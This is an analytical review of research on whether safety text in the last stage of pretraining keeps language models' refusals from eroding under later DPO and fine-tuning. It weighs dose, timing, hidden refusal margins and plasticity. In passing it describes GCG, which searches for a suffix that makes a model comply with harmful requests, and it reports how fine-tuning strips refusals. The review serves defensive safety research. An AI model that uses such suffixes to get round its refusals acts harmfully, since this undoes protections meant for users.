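The 3.0-point protection measured at 504 billion tokens is very uncertain. Its standard deviation across three repetitions was 4.5 points, so a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −8 to +14 points, which includes both no effect and the full effect from the earlier checkpoint. The evidence that protection fades therefore comes mainly from the two lowest doses, 5 million tokens at the early checkpoint and 500 million at the late one.

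Neither the absolute amount of safety text nor the age of the model can explain those two results on its own, since 500 million tokens worked at 49 billion but not at 4 trillion, and 5 million tokens failed even at the early checkpoint. Relative dose fits both results, but so does an account in which the amount of text and the age of the model each matter and the ratio between them has no special role.

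Testing the ratio would require giving an older model a proportionally larger window. At 504 billion tokens, a dose of 1.02 per cent would be about 5 billion tokens, or 23 passes through the 219 million unique tokens of safety text. At 4 trillion, it would be about 41 billion tokens, or 186 passes. For comparison, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the model family used in the main experiment, describes repeating some midtraining sources two or four times. After 186 passes, a model might well have memorised the documents, and any change in its refusals would be hard to interpret. A useful test at that scale would need a much larger safety corpus.

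### What else changes at a later checkpoint

A model that has read 4 trillion tokens differs from one that has read 49 billion in the relative size of its final window and also in how often it refuses after the same DPO. The web branch from the 4-trillion-token checkpoint still refused 99.7 per cent of AdvBench prompts, 70.9 per cent of BeaverTails and 84.7 per cent of XSTest-unsafe, an average of about 85 per cent. The web branch from the early checkpoint averaged 57 per cent.

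These figures limit the protection that any final window could have given. The web branch can't have lost more than 0.3 points on AdvBench or 15.3 on XSTest-unsafe. Even if the safety branch had lost nothing on XSTest-unsafe, the protection there would have been at most 15.3 points, less than the 16.2 in the main experiment.

But the ceiling probably isn't the whole explanation. The safety branch finished a point below the web branch on BeaverTails, where there may have been more room, and four points below it on XSTest-unsafe. Lu and colleagues interpret the result as a limit on relative dose and say it doesn't show that late data can't affect a trained model. A fairer comparison would lengthen DPO, or raise its learning rate, until the mature web branch lost about as much refusal as the early one had. An absence of protection could be clearly attributed to the window only under those conditions.

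Models may also respond less to new kinds of text later in pretraining. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect when they added code to the pretraining of models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. A mix with 80 per cent code gave the best results on Python after fine-tuning if it was introduced early, but if it was introduced at 105 billion tokens, it did much worse than a mix with 10 per cent. Raising the share of code didn't make up for a later start. If safety text behaves the same way, adding 41 billion tokens of it at the end of pretraining might damage the model without restoring the protection. However, they measured prediction loss on code, which is very different from refusal.

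Checkpoints also differ in their learning-rate history. Developers usually lower the rate as pretraining goes on, so using a fixed rate for the final window may lower the rate for an early checkpoint and raise it for a late one. How pretraining ends can affect later forgetting, even apart from the choice of data. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that a short midtraining phase reduced forgetting in OLMo 2 1B by 31 per cent after later training on maths problems. The phase used an optimizer designed to find weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. Lu and colleagues' web and safety branches shared a learning rate at each checkpoint, so the difference in learning-rate history doesn't undermine the comparison between branches, but it does complicate comparisons between checkpoints.

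### Is earlier safety data better?

Other researchers have recommended putting safety data into pretraining early, which seems to conflict with the order test. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each and varied when the safety data began. In three of the settings, it began at the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens, or after 60 per cent. Before that point, the model was trained only on text that a filter had classified as safe. In a fourth setting, the model was trained only on such text throughout.

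The safety data consisted largely of harmful web pages that another model had rewritten to explain the dangers, along with conversations containing requests and refusals. In some runs the researchers also scattered a warning marker through harmful text. When the model wrote an answer, a modified search procedure called SafeBeam could then follow ten candidate continuations at once and drop the half that seemed most likely to lead to the marker.

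Sam and colleagues tested the models after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included refusals, and after further fine-tuning on GSM8K maths problems. They also attacked the models with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that can be added to a harmful request to make a model comply.

| Test | Safest starting point, ordinary sampling | Safest starting point, SafeBeam |
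|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No noticeable difference | 20% or 60% |

The best time to start therefore depended on the test and on how the model produced its answers. With ordinary sampling, starting after a period of safe text often worked better than starting immediately. The evidence for starting early was clearest after the maths fine-tuning, the test closest to Lu and colleagues' experiment. Sam and colleagues plot the attack success rates but don't tabulate them, so the ranking is easier to establish than the size of the differences.

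Their results are compatible with the order test because the safety data, once introduced, continued to the end of pretraining. Whether it began at 0 or 60 per cent of the way through, it was still present in the last billion tokens. Unlike Lu and colleagues' safety-first branch, none of the models trained on safety data early and then went back to ordinary text.

An earlier start also meant more safety data. The interventions were in place for 600 billion, 480 billion and 240 billion tokens in the three settings. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't hold the amount of safety data constant, so some of the benefit of starting early may come from the extra data. Lu and colleagues kept the amount fixed and changed only its position.

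The two experiments also measure different things. Sam and colleagues report how often attacks succeeded after the maths fine-tuning. Their models differed in safety before the fine-tuning, which may explain part of the final difference. It would be useful to know how much less safe each model became during the fine-tuning.

*Beyond Safe Data* supports the view that safety text doesn't need its own window at the end of pretraining. In that study, inserting short reflections on safety at regular intervals through the pretraining text of 1.7-billion-parameter models made fine-tuning attacks substantially less successful. Here too, the safety text continued to the end. All three studies fit a weaker rule than "must come last", which is that a long stretch of text without safety content shouldn't follow the safety text. None of them compares spreading a fixed amount of safety text through pretraining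 with saving the same amount for the end, so it's unclear which would protect refusal better.

### How much do models normally lose?

A better final window helps less when later training removes little refusal, as happened with the Chatbot Arena votes. How much it helps in general therefore depends on whether the large losses of refusal under DPO on UltraFeedback are typical.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured losses of knowledge and reasoning, but not of refusal, in widely used models. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of training, on 12 benchmarks divided into about 100 subjects. For each question, they checked whether the model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. An average score can hide these changes because gains on some questions cancel losses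 on others.

They also corrected for guessing. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right before training and 70 right afterwards, having lost 14 correct answers and gained 4. If it guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, it makes about one lucky guess for every three wrong answers, so its 20 wrong answers before training imply that about 7 of the original 80 were lucky. About 30 per cent of those, or 2 questions, would turn into wrong answers by chance, so the corrected figure for forgetting is 12 per cent rather than 14.

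Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is below 10 per cent, moderate if it is between 10 and 20 per cent, and high if it is above 20 per cent. Instruction tuning produced low to moderate forgetting overall, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training base models on worked reasoning usually produced little forgetting outside those two areas, although one maths model forgot a lot across many subjects. Larger models tended to forget less. Most of the earlier studies they reviewed had reported high forgetting, often in set-ups built to study the problem, but Harmon and colleagues found far less in the training that developers use.

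The refusal losses of both the web and safety branches under DPO on UltraFeedback would count as high on the same scale. These are net losses, so the share of prompts on which a model stopped refusing must have been at least as large. This suggests that the training in the main experiment was unusually damaging, or that the model was unusually fragile. A fragile model is the more likely explanation, because refusal rates after the same DPO were much higher at the 4-trillion-token checkpoint.

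The comparison can't show how typical the loss is, because a model acquires most of its knowledge over the whole of pretraining, whereas Lu and colleagues' models had learned to refuse from a small part of one SFT data set, just before DPO. Refusal learned so recently may be easier to lose. But developers who care about refusal can also put safety examples into the later stages, as the Olmo 3 team did. Large losses are more likely when someone else fine-tunes a released model on data with no safety examples. A protective final window would be most useful in that case, if it worked in mature models.

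### The size and content of real midtraining

Liu and colleagues say that most frontier models now have a midtraining phase, and cite examples in which it takes up 2 to 20 per cent of total training. Ettinger and colleagues midtrained Olmo 3 on 100 billion tokens after as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, a relative dose of about 1.7 per cent. That whole phase is therefore the same relative size as Lu and colleagues' main window. If relative dose is what matters, the midtraining mix could plausibly change how such a model responds to post-training.

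In Olmo 3, the largest synthetic maths source made up 10.7 per cent of the midtraining tokens, one collection of instruction data 5 per cent, and a general reasoning collection just under 2 per cent. The 5 billion tokens of instruction data amount to less than 0.1 per cent of the pretraining before them. A dose of safety text equal to 1 per cent of pretraining would need 59 billion tokens, more than half of the midtraining phase. One pass through Lu and colleagues' safety corpus would be about 0.004 per cent, less than a third of the dose at which they found almost no protection. Their experiment therefore gives little support for trying to protect refusal in a model like Olmo 3 by adding a corpus of that size.

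Real midtraining also mixes its sources, whereas each of the six branches was trained on only one kind of text in its final window. Some evidence suggests that mixing is better for the model's other abilities. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a 160-million-parameter model, a mix with 20 per cent code led to a loss of 2.134 on Python after fine-tuning, compared with 2.219 for a complete switch to code. The mix also caused less forgetting of ordinary web text. It began earlier, at about 13 billion tokens instead of 83 billion, so timing may account for some of the difference. Nobody has yet shown whether safety text would still protect refusal in Lu and colleagues' set-up if it were mixed with maths and code.

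Many developers also average the weights of several models at the end of midtraining. The OLMo 2 team averaged three checkpoints for its 7B model and four for the larger ones. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar procedure for a newer open model, which used the Olmo 3 midtraining mix. Its developers trained three versions on slightly different selections of reasoning and science data, of between 100 and 104 billion tokens, and averaged them with equal weight. The last training data of a merged model therefore includes all the mixes used for the versions that were averaged. Averaging might weaken an imprint that only one version carried, but Lu and colleagues didn't test merged models.

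## How can two models score the same after SFT and still respond differently?

Lu and colleagues compared web and safety branches that refused almost the same share of harmful requests after SFT. The same DPO then reduced refusals by a third more in the web branch than in the safety branch. The branches may already have differed after SFT in how firmly they refused, which a count of refusals doesn't measure. Or they may have refused equally firmly, and DPO then affected them differently.

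If the models differed in firmness, a more sensitive test after SFT could have predicted the result, and a developer wouldn't have needed to know what the models had trained on. This wouldn't be path dependence in the strict sense, because the response would have depended on present behaviour that the scores missed, but it would still mislead anyone who relied on the scores. If the update acted differently on models that behaved alike, no test of their behaviour could have predicted the result.

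### What a count of refusals hides

A model's margin on a harmful request is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of refusing to its probability of complying. Roughly, the model refuses when the margin is above zero and complies when it is below. Lu and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so a refusal that is barely more probable than compliance counts the same as one that is nearly certain.

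Suppose, as an invented example, that two models' margins vary from prompt to prompt along a normal curve. Model A's margins have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and model B's have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the share of prompts a model refuses is

$$R = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The ratio is 2 for both models, so both refuse 97.7 per cent. The table shows what happens when further training lowers every margin by the same amount.

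| Fall in every margin | Model A refuses | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 50.0% |

When training lowers both models' margins by 2, model A's refusal rate falls by about 48 points and model B's by about 23. B has about 25 points of protection relative to A only because its margins started further above zero on most prompts.

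Real models can also change internally without any change in their yes-or-no scores. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues added random noise to the weights of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and retested their knowledge, maths, coding and refusal. The scores stayed the same up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed, while measures based on the probabilities of answers changed smoothly. Chen and colleagues call the region where scores stay the same a basin, and suggest that within it a model may change only in how confident its predictions are. Two models could therefore have equal scores while one is much closer to the edge of the basin.

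Models differed in how much change their refusal behavior could withstand. In the Llama and Qwen models, the basin for refusal was as wide as the one for general language ability, but in the Mistral model it was much narrower. These results may apply less well to the branches in the main experiment, because basins were less pronounced in smaller models. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, scores changed gradually. Chen and colleagues also argue that a threshold doesn't fully explain the flat scores, since the wording of answers often changed within a basin while the final answer stayed correct.

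The published refusal results allow a rough check of the simplest hidden-margin explanation, in which each update lowers every margin in both branches by the same amount. If that were right, an update that reduces refusal more in the web branch should also reduce it more in the safety branch. GRPO on common divisors reduced refusal more than DPO on the Chatbot Arena votes did in the web branch (16.9 points against 9.1), but slightly less in the safety branch (6.1 against 6.8). Chance could explain this mismatch, because the safety branch's drop under GRPO had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across repetitions. The comparison is at most weak evidence that margins aren't the full explanation.

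### How the same update could act differently

On the other explanation, the two models have the same margins after SFT but the margins respond differently to training. Write $m(\theta)$ for the margin on one prompt when the weights are $\theta$, $L(\theta)$ for the loss that the new training minimises, and $\eta$ for the learning rate. One small step of gradient descent, the basic method of training, changes the margin by approximately

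$$\Delta m \approx -\eta\,\nabla m(\theta)\cdot\nabla L(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla m$ gives the rate at which the margin changes as each weight increases, and $\nabla L$ gives the same for the loss. If the weight changes that reduce the loss also tend to reduce the margin, training makes refusal less secure. Two models can have the same margin on every test prompt but different gradients, so the same training data can lower the margin more in one than in the other.

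Liu and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain how midtraining could reduce forgetting. Let $J_P$ be a model's loss on pretraining text and $J_T$ its loss on the fine-tuning data, whose lowest possible value is $J_T^\star$. If fine-tuning takes $K$ sufficiently small steps from weights $\theta_0$ to $\theta_K$, then

$$J_P(\theta_K)-J_P(\theta_0)\;\le\;-\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\nabla J_P(\theta_k)\cdot\nabla J_T(\theta_k)\;+\;L_P\,\eta\,\big(J_T(\theta_0)-J_T^\star\big)$$

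where $L_P$ limits how sharply the gradient of $J_P$ can change. The left side is the amount of forgetting. On the right, the sum captures conflict, meaning how far steps that help with the new data hurt on the old. The last term grows with how much the model still has to learn from the new data. Midtraining can affect either term only by changing the weights from which fine-tuning starts.

Liu and colleagues' argument is a theoretical sketch that gives only an upper limit on forgetting. It concerns the loss on pretraining text, so applying it to refusal is an analogy. If the analogy holds, the gap between the web and safety branches more likely comes from conflict than from a difference in how much they had left to learn. The two branches were about equally accurate at arithmetic before and after GRPO, so they probably had similar amounts left to learn.

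Two networks can give identical outputs and still respond differently to the same update. For example, a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, might multiply its input by $a$ and then by $b$. The settings $a=b=1$ and $a=4$, $b=0.25$ give the same output for every input. If an update adds 0.01 to each weight, then for an input of 1, the first network's output rises from 1 to about 1.020 and the second's to about 1.043, roughly twice the increase. With ordinary gradient descent, the second output would change about eight times as much as the first, because the adjustment to each weight is proportional to the other weight.

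Some changes to a language model's weights also leave its outputs unchanged. Its attention layers relate each token to earlier ones by comparing a "query" with a set of "keys". In the standard design, doubling the weights that produce queries and halving those that produce keys leaves the comparison unchanged. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), a study of how different weights can give the same outputs, research on trained networks has found that weight settings that perform well tend to lie in large connected regions.

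But many differences in weights have no effect on learning. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) lists reordering neurons among the changes that leave a network's function intact. If two neurons swap places along with all their connections, the network will also learn exactly as it would have before. So two models with identical outputs may or may not learn differently. Models with similar benchmark scores have more room to differ, because only their average performance on the tests has to be similar.

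Models that share their early training are likely to end up in the same low-loss region of weight space. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of a model from the same checkpoint with the data in different orders. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) recounts that when the copies had shared an early phase of training, the loss stayed low all along a straight line between their final weights. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same tendency in language models fine-tuned from a common checkpoint.

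Lu and colleagues cite the 2020 work as evidence that the training path has a lasting effect, but that work doesn't explain their result. Their branches shared 49 billion tokens of training, so the branches may well have stayed in the same region. If anything, that is a reason to expect them to respond alike.

Models in the same region can still differ in important ways. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) restates a 2022 finding by Yunis and colleagues that several highly accurate networks from one such region had few correct predictions in common. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares two post-training methods, GRPO and evolution strategies, the second of which tries random changes to the weights. The two methods produced models with similar accuracy but changed the weights in different ways, and the straight line between the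 models crossed no region of poor performance. These findings leave open the possibility that models in one region respond differently to further training, but they don't show that this happens.

### Is it a difference in plasticity?

Plasticity, a network's capacity to keep learning, is more directly relevant. Lu and colleagues cite two older studies of it (Lyle et al., 2023; Dohare et al., 2024). According to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt et al., 2026), this earlier research found that image models became worse at learning new data after repeated rounds of training. Han and colleagues studied plasticity in language models by varying weight decay, a setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step of pretraining.

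Researchers pretrained Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of up to 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, and measured their performance on each. Some models with similar pretraining losses performed differently after fine-tuning, and some with higher losses outperformed those with lower ones. In one set of OLMo 2 1B models, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave a pretraining loss of 2.609. Weight decays of 0.3 and 1.0 gave higher losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but those models did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

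This result is good evidence that a standard score can fail to predict how well a language model will adapt. It is weaker evidence that late pretraining data has a lasting effect, because the models differed in an optimizer setting, not in their training data. Han and colleagues also compared the models before SFT, and measured how well the models gained new skills instead of how much of an old behaviour they lost.

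*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) varied the data instead. It trained models with 5 to 27 million parameters on one of eight languages and then on Vietnamese. How well they learned Vietnamese depended on the first language, and English was consistently the best first language. These models are tiny, and switching languages is a much bigger change than using a different final window of pretraining data, but the result shows that the content of earlier text can affect later learning.

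A general loss of plasticity is a poor explanation for the refusal gap, because the safety branch learned arithmetic about as well as the web branch. The safety text seems to have reduced the damage to refusal while barely reducing the model's ability to learn the new task.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied this sort of damage in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They pretrained small models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and then added noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise worsened its prediction of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. A hidden threshold can't easily explain these results, because prediction loss varies smoothly. The results suggest that changes of similar size can damage one model more than another because of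 differences in how the models trained.

The effect also appeared in a released 1B model from the original OLMo series. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but after instruction tuning it scored more than 2 per cent lower on several standard benchmarks. Springer and colleagues didn't find this in the 7B model when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

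Refusal in the main experiment went in the opposite direction. The web branch from the 4-trillion-token checkpoint kept far more refusal than the web branch from the 49-billion-token checkpoint. Springer and colleagues measured the loss of abilities learned in pretraining, whereas the models in the main experiment learned to refuse during SFT. A model with more pretraining may gain larger refusal margins from the same SFT, and these could outweigh any greater sensitivity.

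### The experiment's internal measurements

Lu and colleagues considered whether there was a simpler cause, that DPO hardly changed the safety branch. They measured how much the weights changed relative to their size, how far the hidden states (the model's internal activations) drifted, and how much the models' probabilities shifted on preference data held back from training. The figures for weights and hidden states come from a single repetition, and the last two rows are averages of three repetitions.

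| Change during DPO | Web branch | Safety branch |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, by step 200 | 0.001656 | 0.001656 |
| Weights, by the end | 0.001667 | 0.001668 |
| Hidden states, harmful prompts | 0.0187 | 0.0192 |
| Hidden states, harmless prompts | 0.0156 | 0.0157 |
| Hidden states, borderline prompts | 0.0201 | 0.0224 |
| Log-probabilities on held-out answers | 0.1058 | 0.0987 |
| Spread of next-token probabilities on held-out answers | 0.0162 | 0.0146 |

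DPO changed the weights by 1.667 parts per thousand in the web branch and 1.668 in the safety branch. Hidden states also drifted by similar amounts, slightly more in the safety branch. This rules out the explanation that the safety branch kept its refusals because DPO barely changed it.

The similar update sizes rule out little else. The optimizers normally used for language models rescale each adjustment, so the total size of an update depends largely on the learning rate and the number of steps. Both were the same here, so we would expect similar sizes for almost any pair of similar models. Updates of equal size can also point in different directions or, as in the two-weight example, have different effects on the output.

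The safety branch lost about 25 per cent less refusal. The model's probabilities on held-out answers also shifted 7 to 10 per cent less in that branch, which could explain some of the protection, but the two measures are too different to say how much.

Lu and colleagues also tried a probe based on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chat models depends heavily on a single direction in the activations. Measuring how far the hidden states pointed in that direction didn't cleanly separate the two branches. A difference could still exist elsewhere in the activations, or only on prompts close to the threshold. Lu and colleagues don't claim to have found a mechanism, and their measurements fit either explanation.

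Liu and colleagues also compared hidden states in models fine-tuned on code. Models that had gone through code midtraining changed less during fine-tuning, especially in the final layer. By the end of SFT, their representations were very similar to those of models without code midtraining, so little of the earlier difference was still visible. The measure compares overall patterns of activation, though, and could miss a small difference that matters for one behaviour.

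### Scores with little room to differ

Some of the scores that matched in the main experiment would probably have matched even if the models had learned very different things, because the scores were close to chance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, has four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent. The safety branch scored 24.8 per cent after SFT, and the web and safety branches scored 25.8 and 25.2 per cent after DPO.

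Scores on two of the other capability tests were also close to chance. After SFT, the safety branch scored 55.2 per cent on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50, and 28.7 on ARC-Challenge, a science test where guessing gives about 25. Its score was well above chance only on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage (51.4 per cent, where guessing gives 25). The average of the four tests is therefore weak evidence of whether the branches were equally capable.

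Instruction following was weak as well. IFEval checks whether answers obey instructions that a program can verify, such as a required length or format. After DPO, the web branch met every instruction in 17.0 per cent of prompts and the safety branch in 16.8. These scores were high enough to leave some room for a difference, but models can satisfy a few of the prompts by accident, and the safety branch's score had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across repetitions. A small gap in this ability could easily have gone unnoticed.

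After DPO, the two branches favoured the better answer in held-out UltraFeedback pairs 49.3 and 50.0 per cent of the time, no better than chance. DPO did slightly widen the advantage of preferred over rejected answers, by a little more in the safety branch. But because neither branch shows any sign of having learned to rank the answers, their similar accuracies can't establish that they learned equally from DPO. The arithmetic runs are much better evidence of equal learning, because both branches clearly improved.

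Refusal had the opposite problem, with both branches close to the top of the scale after SFT. Percentage points can mislead there because the same change in a model's tendencies moves a rate near 90 per cent less than one near 50. To correct for this, researchers often convert each rate $R$ into log-odds, $\ln\big(R/(1-R)\big)$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent.

In the main DPO run, the web branch's refusal rate fell from 89.5 to 57.3 per cent, or from about 2.14 to 0.29 in log-odds. The safety branch's rate fell from 88.2 to 64.2 per cent, or from about 2.01 to 0.58 in log-odds. The table gives the size of the fall in this run and two others, calculated from the average refusal rates.

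| Model and further training | Web branch's fall in log-odds | Safety branch's fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO on UltraFeedback | 1.85 | 1.43 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO on Chatbot Arena | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-1B, DPO on UltraFeedback | 1.32 | 0.56 |

The safety branch still lost less in every run, so the difference between the branches isn't caused by measuring in percentage points. This check is most useful for Pythia, because its branches started almost five points apart.

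Converting refusal rates to log-odds doesn't rule out hidden margins, however. In the invented example, lowering every margin by 2 reduces the log-odds of model A's refusal rate by about 3.8 and of model B's by only 2.7, even though the two models learned identically. Finding how far each prompt was from the threshold requires measurements on individual prompts, because it can't be recovered from an average rate.

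### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The most direct approach is to record the probability of refusal on each prompt before and after the update. If hidden margins explain the protection, refusal in the safety branch should typically have been further above the threshold after SFT, and the update should have lowered the log-odds of refusal on each prompt by about the same amount in both branches. If the update acted differently on the two branches, the probabilities should match after SFT and then fall by different amounts. Both could be true, and the same data would show how much each contributed.

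A refusal can begin in many ways, so the probability of one phrase such as "I cannot" isn't enough to measure how likely a model is to refuse. Experimenters could instead sample many answers to each prompt at an ordinary temperature and calculate the share that refuse. A prompt refused in 34 of 64 samples and another refused in all 64 would both usually count as refusals under greedy decoding, but further training is much more likely to make the model comply with the first.

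With such counts, experimenters could compare the branches only on prompts that both were equally likely to refuse after SFT. If refusal still eroded more in one branch, that would be strong evidence that the update itself acted differently. They would need to choose the prompts with one set of samples and measure the starting point with a fresh set, because the counts are noisy and some prompts would appear to match only by chance.

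Repeated sampling has already improved predictions in maths. Suppose two models each answer 40 per cent of problems correctly on the first attempt. One always solves the same 40 problems out of 100 and never the rest, while the other has a 40 per cent chance on every problem. With 64 attempts per problem, the first still solves 40 and the second solves practically all 100. The second also has much more to gain from GRPO, which gets no learning signal from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong.

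Kang and colleagues tested this idea on SFT models trained on different data sets. They gave each model 64 attempts at each problem, counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct, and tried to use the results to predict the model's first-attempt accuracy after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Predictor after SFT | Rank correlation with final accuracy | Share of variation predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
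| Llama 3 8B | First-attempt accuracy | 0.69 | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | Solved within 64 attempts | 0.94 | 92% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | First-attempt accuracy | 0.70 | 73% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Solved within 64 attempts | 0.98 | 98% |

Here, much of the apparent difference in how models would learn was visible in their behaviour after SFT when the test allowed enough attempts. This supports the hidden-margin explanation as a general possibility, but it doesn't show that the same holds for refusal or for models whose pretraining differed.

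*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports no significant correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after GRPO, whether the models had one attempt or many. It used the same number of attempts before and after GRPO, so it didn't directly test Kang and colleagues' predictor. But SFT on just eight corrupted examples raised accuracy after GRPO to 69.3 per cent, from 35.0 without any SFT. The study suggests that SFT taught the model the form of an answer, which reinforcement learning needed as a starting point.

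Harder prompts can also expose hidden margins. If a change of wording lowers every margin by 2, model A in the invented example refuses 50 per cent of the harder prompts and model B about 75 per cent, before any further training. Experimenters could disguise the harmful purpose of a request, or supply the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. If the web and safety branches still matched as the prompts got harder, hidden margins would be a much less likely explanation. A difference would be harder to interpret, because the safety text contained harmful scenarios and might have made the safety branch better at recognising disguised requests.

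Adding noise to the weights, as Springer and colleagues did, takes little compute and would test how fragile refusal is. But the result may be a poor guide to the effect of a particular update. Chen and colleagues found that most random weight changes within a certain size did not lower a model's scores, whereas changes of the same size in carefully chosen directions destroyed them. Ordinary fine-tuning did an intermediate amount of damage, and did more when its data differed from the model's earlier training data.

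A short trial of the intended update avoids this problem because it moves the weights in the direction that matters. The trial alone can't show which of the two explanations is right, but a developer choosing between checkpoints doesn't need to know. It should use the planned data and settings, and compare both how much each checkpoint changes and where it ends up. In the main experiment, the safety branch began DPO with less refusal than the web branch but overtook it during training. A trial that stopped early and measured only refusal rates could have led a developer to choose the wrong branch.

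Kang and colleagues, whose reinforcement learning runs took up to five days each, suggest running the full stage on a few SFT models and using those results to predict how the others would perform. They warn against stopping every run early and keeping the one that is ahead, because the model that improves fastest at first doesn't always finish best.

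## Has hidden dependence on earlier training been found in other settings?

Similar effects with other skills and other kinds of earlier training would make the refusal experiment easier to trust. The closest parallel comes from Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They taught small language models about music or how to follow instructions, then fine-tuned them on something else. Models that had seen some of the music or instruction data during pretraining kept more of what they had learned, even though the difference was barely visible in their losses after post-training.

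### Early exposure to post-training data

Feng and colleagues trained each model in three stages. They pretrained it on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text from the C4 collection, then post-trained it on a smaller data set for a particular skill, and finally fine-tuned it on 200 million tokens of different material. In some runs they also mixed part of the skill data into the pretraining text, which they call early exposure. The main models had 135 million parameters. "Post-training" is broader here than SFT, since for music it meant predicting more text about music, but it comes at the same point in the sequence.

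In the clearest test, models learned music and then had a final round of fine-tuning on chemistry. The researchers prepared sets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens of music text and included 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of a set in each model's pretraining. The largest amount was only about 3 per cent of the pretraining text. Before the chemistry stage, every model trained on music until its loss on held-out music text stopped improving, so the differences between models can't come from stopping some of them too early.

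After post-training, the loss on music was nearly the same whatever share of music a model had seen early. After the chemistry fine-tuning, models that had seen a larger share early had lower music loss, for all three sizes of music set. The refusal experiment showed the same pattern. The losses appear only as points on graphs, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

A hidden threshold is a less likely explanation here than in the refusal experiment, because loss varies smoothly, but equal average losses can still hide differences between individual passages.

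The models with early exposure had also seen more music data in total, which might explain their advantage. To test this, the researchers showed every model each piece of music text exactly once, in either pretraining or post-training. Moving data into pretraining now made the loss on music worse right after post-training, because less data was left for that stage, but better after the chemistry fine-tuning. A developer choosing by the post-training loss would have picked the model with no early exposure, which had the worst loss on music after the chemistry fine-tuning.

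The fixed-budget test shows that the timing of the data matters as well as its quantity. It doesn't show an imprint in the strict sense, because the models already differed after post-training. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best division of the data lies between the two extremes, but they also describe the final loss as falling consistently as more of the data moved into pretraining. If so, moving all of it would be best for retention, and a compromise would make sense only for a developer who also cares about performance before any fine-tuning.

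Gentler fine-tuning usually preserves more of the old skill but teaches less of the new one, so comparing models at a single learning rate can be misleading. The researchers therefore varied the settings of both post-training and fine-tuning. For each kind of pretraining, they kept only the models that no other model beat on both skills. Early exposure gave a lower loss on the old skill for the same loss on the new one in all four sequences they tested: music then chemistry, music then instructions, instructions then chemistry, and instructions then music.

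Results for models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 20 billion tokens, were less uniform and depended on the data. Early exposure helped when the skill was music, and when the post-training data was the SFT mixture from Tulu 3, which includes chat, maths, code and some safety examples. It gave no noticeable benefit in this trade-off when the post-training data was FLAN, the older instruction data set that the smaller models had used.

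In the larger models that went from music to instructions, the ranking of the training methods was visible after 6 per cent of the fine-tuning and stayed the same to the end. This is encouraging for developers who want to compare checkpoints with a short trial. But the study used only supervised fine-tuning as the last stage, so it can't show whether early exposure would also help under DPO or reinforcement learning.

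How a model learned the skill during post-training also affected how well it kept the skill later. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, improved retention in models of both sizes. Mixing 1 per cent general web text into post-training helped the smaller models but made little difference at 1 billion parameters. A team that can't change a model's pretraining may therefore still have some influence over how well a skill lasts.

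Feng and colleagues also looked for a similar pattern in a released model, OLMo 2 7B. They fine-tuned its SFT checkpoint on 52 million tokens of chemistry text and measured the change in loss on 50,000 of its SFT examples. Loss rose less on familiar examples, meaning those the base model could already predict well. Among examples with similar losses after SFT, it rose about a quarter as much on familiar examples as on unfamiliar ones. This is only a correlation, because they didn't vary the pretraining data, and familiar examples might differ in other ways. But the relationship held within individual sources of SFT data, so it doesn't merely reflect differences between sources such as maths and chat.

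### Why might early exposure make a skill last?

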